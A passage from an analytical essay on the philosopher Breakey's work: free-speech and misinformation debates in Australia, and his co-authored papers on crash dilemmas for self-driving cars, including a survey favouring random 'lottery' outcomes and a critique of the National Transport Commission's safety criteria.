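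The letter's critics replied that some of its signatories had themselves tried to silence people, and that the threat was exaggerated. They could also argue that criticism, boycotts and refusing to work with someone are uses of freedom too. When staff at J.K. Rowling's publisher refused to work on her book because of her comments on transgender issues, they were acting on their own convictions. The people whose dignity is under debate also bear most of the burden of tolerance. These are good replies to anyone who thinks speech should have no consequences, but Breakey doesn't think that, and they don't refute his point about proportion. His point about democracy depends on how many people have been shut out, which a list of well-known cases can't establish.

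In November 2024 the Australian government withdrew a misinformation bill that would have given the media regulator power over how digital platforms handle false content likely to cause serious harm, for example to public health or elections. Breakey wrote that regulating speech in a democracy will always be an ethical minefield. He had given a fuller reason in his article on manipulation, where he argued that officials who set out to suppress falsehoods may begin to suppress true information they think is misleading, and then true information that is politically inconvenient. He thought Twitter had arguably done both during the pandemic, when it secretly restricted some accurate posts at the urging of US government agencies.

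Supporters of such laws worry that false claims can lead people to refuse vaccines, distrust fair elections or ignore warnings in an emergency, and that corrections often come too late. The Ethics Centre's *Free speech has failed us* argues that open debate has empowered people who use their reach to push an ideology, leaving those who follow the rules "shuffling footnotes and politely yelling reasons into the void". It defends *The Conversation*, which had recently run a version of Breakey's essay on arguing well, for banning climate change denial from its comments in 2019.

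The Twitter case also partly supports regulation. The company acted in secret and without such a statute, and a public law with published rules and a right of appeal might have made the abuse harder. Platforms already decide what to remove and promote, so withdrawing the bill left those decisions mostly with private companies. But Breakey's worry about true but inconvenient information is a serious objection to any law that lets officials or companies restrict a claim because it might mislead people.

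In September 2025 Breakey criticised "safe speech" rules, which restrict what people may say in order to protect others from harm. He argued that those who enforce them have to take political sides, and often have to choose which of two opposed minorities to protect at the other's expense. The best argument for the rules is that people who expect slurs or threats may stay away from a debate, so an organiser who does nothing has in effect chosen who will attend. This argument justifies banning threats and personal abuse, and such a ban can protect both minorities equally. Breakey's objection is much stronger against rules that ban opinions because some listeners find them harmful, since each group may sincerely feel threatened by what the other believes.

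## Self-driving cars and the turn to AI ethics, 2021 to 2026

Breakey's two papers on self-driving cars are about what a car should do when it can no longer avoid killing or seriously hurting someone. He wrote them with three colleagues at Griffith: Amir Rafiee and Abdul Sattar, who work in information technology, and Yong Wu of the business school. In the first, they report what 516 Australians thought the car should do. In the second, they criticise Australia's National Transport Commission, which develops national transport rules, for not making companies address the question. Both papers cover autonomous vehicles (AVs) that never need a human to take over, which are levels 4 and 5 on the standard scale of driving automation.

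Rafiee is the first author of both papers, and the authors do not state who contributed what. In *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a solo paper on the same survey, Rafiee writes that he proposed the survey's most unusual feature, a car that chooses between outcomes at random. The clearest sign of Breakey's influence is a passage on the moral weight of people's expectations. It cites one of Breakey's articles and does not appear in Rafiee's solo paper. All four authors share credit for the arguments in the two papers, but some of those arguments may owe little to Breakey.

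### Six crashes and a lottery

In a 2023 conference paper, *People's Perception and Expectation of Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles*, Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues describe a survey they ran between August and October 2021. They recruited adults online through SurveyMonkey, aiming to match the age profile of the population. Respondents read six crash scenarios, each with an explanation of the legal position, and picked the outcome they found most acceptable. Every scenario also offered an "Objective Decision System", under which the car would choose at random among the possible outcomes, giving each an equal chance.

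This lottery came first in five of the six scenarios. The table gives its share of all 516 answers, followed by the preferences of the people who chose something else.

| Scenario | Chose the lottery | Preference among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail on a mountain road: the passenger dies or a bystander does | 55% | 67% would let the passenger die |
| Five people are crossing illegally: the car hits one or more of them or kills a cyclist | 54% | 58% would hit the people crossing |
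| A pallet falls from a truck: the passenger dies, a motorcyclist without a helmet dies, or the car badly injures one with a helmet | 37% | 67% would injure the rider with the helmet |
| A pedestrian crosses illegally while a motorcyclist follows too closely: one of them dies | 47% | 83% would brake and save the pedestrian |
| Five people are crossing lawfully: the car hits one or more of them or kills its five passengers | 56% | No clear preference |
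| One person is crossing lawfully: the car kills that person or its three passengers | 58% | No clear preference |

Some of these results are close enough that the gap could easily be due to chance. In the fourth scenario, about 242 people chose the lottery and 228 chose braking, and in the pallet case the lottery lost by about 25 votes.

The paper concludes that Australians care more about who broke the law than about how many people die. This rests mainly on the second scenario, where about 138 people, roughly a quarter of the sample, would have hit the people crossing illegally. More than half chose the lottery instead, and nobody knows what they would have picked without it. In the last two scenarios, the pedestrians had the right of way, but respondents did not clearly favour them over the passengers. This also fits the conclusion poorly, although the passengers were blameless too.

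It is also hard to tell why people liked the lottery. Some may think chance is fair, and others may not want to choose who dies. In the first scenario, 62% of people with a high-school education chose the lottery, against 40% of those with a postgraduate degree. The paper suggests that people who have studied at university may feel more confident about their own moral views. If so, some of the other respondents probably chose the lottery because they were unsure. The name "Objective Decision System" may also have made the lottery sound better than a coin toss.

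### What a lottery can settle

Rafiee and colleagues point out that societies already use lotteries to select jurors and to decide who gets a scarce vaccine. A lottery prevents prejudice and bribery, and no individual has to decide who dies. This makes it attractive when two people have equal claims and the car can save only one.

The survey applied the lottery much more widely than that. On the mountain road, the bystander had nothing to do with the emergency, and Rafiee accepts that the car could not legally kill the bystander to save its passenger. A lottery would make the car do this half the time. In the pallet scenario, two of the three outcomes are deaths, so a lottery would kill someone two times in three, though the car could avoid any death. In the last scenario, a lottery would kill two people on average, twice as many as a car that always hit the pedestrian. The authors leave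 open whether the odds should favour the larger group, though they cite two legal scholars who prefer equal odds.

Despite the hope behind the proposal, a lottery does not relieve people of responsibility either. A company that installs one has decided that bystanders will sometimes die so that its passengers can live.

In his 2025 paper, Rafiee limits the lottery to outcomes that are already justifiable and makes it a last resort after three rules. First, the car should prefer injuring someone to killing someone. Second, if a death is unavoidable, it should confine the harm to those who created the danger and protect people who acted lawfully. Third, if everyone involved is at fault, it should avoid killing anyone intentionally.

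These rules settle all six scenarios, so the option that respondents most often ranked first never decides the outcome. In the last two, the car kills its passengers, five in one and three in the other, to protect pedestrians, although respondents had no clear preference between the two groups. The policy here rests on legal and moral argument, though Rafiee describes it as grounded in Australian moral preferences. His treatment of the pallet scenario also seems unfair, because the car hits one motorcyclist rather than the other for having taken the precaution of wearing a helmet.

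### Public opinion and reasonable expectations

The survey was partly a response to the Moral Machine, a 2018 online experiment that gathered more than 39 million decisions about similar crashes from people around the world. Its designers asked people to choose between victims who differed in age, sex, fitness and social status, among other things, and found a strong preference for saving the young. Rafiee and colleagues left such choices out of their survey. They also explained the law to their respondents, which the Moral Machine's designers had not done.

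They give several reasons for the omission. A German government ethics commission said in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between potential victims by age, sex or physical or mental condition. They also compare such distinctions with discrimination in hiring. An employer may turn down a blind applicant for air traffic control, because the job requires sight, but has no such reason to turn down someone for being over 40. A car's sensors may also be unable to judge a stranger's age in the fraction of a second before a crash.

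The comparison with hiring is not entirely convincing. Whether an air traffic controller is over 40 makes no difference to the aircraft, but a child who dies loses more years of life than an 80-year-old does. The paper's better argument is that liberal democracies insist on treating people as equals in high-stakes decisions, even if ordinary citizens respond to many differences between them. This claim is about public rules, so someone can accept it and still think a child's death is worse.

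By removing these options, the authors accepted that public opinion should not decide everything. They still think that policy must take account of it, partly because people will not buy cars whose behaviour appals them. They also have a moral reason, citing Breakey's article *When normal is normative* (2022) for the view that principles such as consent, reciprocity and fairness can make it right to conform to certain reasonable expectations. To take an example that is not theirs, suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crossing because drivers normally stop there. A driver who fails to stop has broken a practice that the pedestrian was relying on, and that the driver also relies on when walking.

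Breakey's point supports the survey less than it might seem to, because respondents said which outcome they found acceptable, not what they expected cars to do, and nobody yet relies on an AV to handle a falling pallet in a particular way. It gives more support to habits that road users already depend on, such as braking for a person ahead. It also counts against the lottery, because nobody can rely on a car that might do either of two things. Rafiee sees some advantage in this unpredictability. He argues that if pedestrians knew cars would always favour them, they might become careless, and malicious people could stop cars whenever they liked.

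### The missing ethics criterion

In November 2018 the National Transport Commission's *Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems* set out how companies should bring AVs to the Australian market. Before selling an automated driving system, a company would have to certify that it met eleven safety criteria, on matters such as cybersecurity, obeying traffic law and dealing with police and emergency services. The Commission considered a separate criterion on ethics and rejected it. Transport ministers endorsed the Commission's approach that month. By early 2024 the federal transport department was writing the criteria, unchanged, into the national vehicle standards.

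In the 2024 conference paper *Government's Response to Ethical Dilemmas in Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues challenge two of the Commission's reasons against a separate ethics criterion. One was that the other criteria already covered most of the ethics. For example, those criteria require a car to put safety ahead of strict obedience to the road rules when necessary, and to interact safely with vulnerable people such as motorcyclists. The Commission thought a separate criterion would overlap with these and might contradict them.

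The authors answer with a test case. An AV is on a highway with a motorcyclist close behind when a child appears from between parked cars. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist crashes into it and dies, but if it carries on, it kills the child.

They single out four criteria as the most relevant, and none of them settles the case:

- **Safe design and validation.** A company can justify how it designed and tested its car without having decided what the car should do here.
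- **Operational design domain.** The car must stay within the conditions it can handle, but the child may appear on a road and in weather that it handles well.
- **Minimal risk condition.** A car that cannot drive safely must reduce the risk, for instance by stopping. Here, stopping kills the motorcyclist.
- **On-road behavioural competency.** The car must avoid accidents and protect vulnerable road users, and the child and the motorcyclist are both vulnerable.

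The case shows that a company could meet the criteria without deciding whom its car would protect, but it may be an easier case than the authors think. Drivers are supposed to brake for a child, and whoever is behind them is supposed to leave enough room. In the survey's very similar fourth scenario, 83% of those who did not choose the lottery would have braked. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) appeals to the way law and morality already distribute responsibility to argue that a car should not swerve around someone in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk. The same approach favours braking here, because the motorcyclist was responsible for keeping a safe distance.

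Rafiee and colleagues are less fair to the National Transport Commission when they write that it excluded ethics from its discussions. Two philosophers, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, had made a similar complaint in 2018, arguing that ethics is part of the concept of safety. The Commission replied that it had discussed ethics and had rejected only a separate criterion for it. Rafiee and colleagues repeat the philosophers' point that nobody can call a car safe without deciding how much harm is acceptable. This is true, but the Commission could say that its criteria already contain such a decision.

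It also had a reason that the paper hardly discusses: countries had not agreed on what counts as acceptable ethical decision-making by a car. The paper says ethics should be included even without a consensus, but does not explain what a company would then have to do.

### Can a car avoid dilemmas altogether?

The other reason they attack comes from two Swedish researchers, Johansson and Nilsson (2016), who argue in *Disarming the Trolley Problem* that a self-driving car need not choose whom to kill. (In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.) Their car would estimate how well it could handle a surprise and adjust its driving to match. For example, it might pass a row of parked cars slowly enough to stop for a child. Dilemmas would then be as rare as any other risk that engineers accept.

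Rafiee and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee every hazard, and mention the fatal crashes of a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. They add that a very cautious car might keep stopping unexpectedly, which would confuse other drivers and could be dangerous. Steven Shladover, a researcher on automated driving, had also warned the Commission that cars would not achieve the ability the Swedish paper describes.

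These replies show that dilemmas will sometimes happen, but Johansson and Nilsson claim only that they can be made acceptably rare. The two crashes are weak evidence on that point, since neither involved a choice between victims. The paper's comparison with insurance is more useful. People insure their houses although most houses never burn down, and a company could likewise prepare its cars for a dilemma that most of them will never face. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the drawbacks, including the risk that a car will mistake an ordinary situation for a dilemma and do something drastic.

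Other critics object to the way philosophers describe these crashes. Lundgren (2020), in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, argues that trolley cases offer two options with known results, whereas a real car has many options and only rough information about each. In the case of the child, the car could brake gently or hard, and the motorcyclist might survive either. Nyholm and Smids, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, also find important differences between programming a car and solving the trolley problem, though they agree that companies must plan for unavoidable collisions.

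The ethical choice remains under uncertainty, though it is harder to see. A company still has to decide how hard its car should brake when someone is close behind, and therefore how much to endanger the motorcyclist to protect the child. The car would face this kind of choice far more often than a choice between two certain deaths. This is a better argument for the paper's position than its own test case.

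Lundgren thinks policymakers should first address how safe AVs must be and how to measure their safety. This order is sensible because safety requirements affect every journey, while dilemmas arise on very few. But a large fleet will sometimes encounter dilemmas, so companies cannot ignore them just because a single car is unlikely to face one.

### What a criterion could require

Rafiee and colleagues call for a mandatory ethics criterion but do not draft one. Their closing remarks contain only the much weaker request that ethics be part of future discussions. In a policy paper, the UK Government similarly proposes to hold the makers of self-driving systems accountable for the systems performing "in a safe and ethical manner", a phrase that would need much more detail.

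The authors offer companies three objectives: to be open about their cars' priorities and about who is to blame for an accident, to treat people fairly whatever their age, gender, race or status, and to avoid putting buyers off. The first and last can conflict, because an honest company might have to tell customers that its car would drive off a cliff with them inside. The most likely buyers may also be the hardest to reassure. In the survey's first scenario, 26% of people who already owned a partly automated car would have killed the bystander to save the passenger, compared with 12% of everyone else.

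A criterion that doesn't say what the right answer is could still be useful if it required each company to state what its car will do when a collision is unavoidable, give reasons, and show in tests that the car does it. This would suit the Commission's system, which already requires companies to explain and defend their own safety processes. Publishing the answers would let other road users know what to expect, which matters on Breakey's account of expectations. It would also let critics judge each company by its own public statements, much as Breakey and his colleagues had earlier judged institutions by their professed values.

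However, a company could meet such a requirement by openly adopting a bad policy. The regulator would need the power to reject some policies, such as choosing victims by age or sex, or swerving into a bystander to save a passenger. It could do that without deciding which remaining policy was best.
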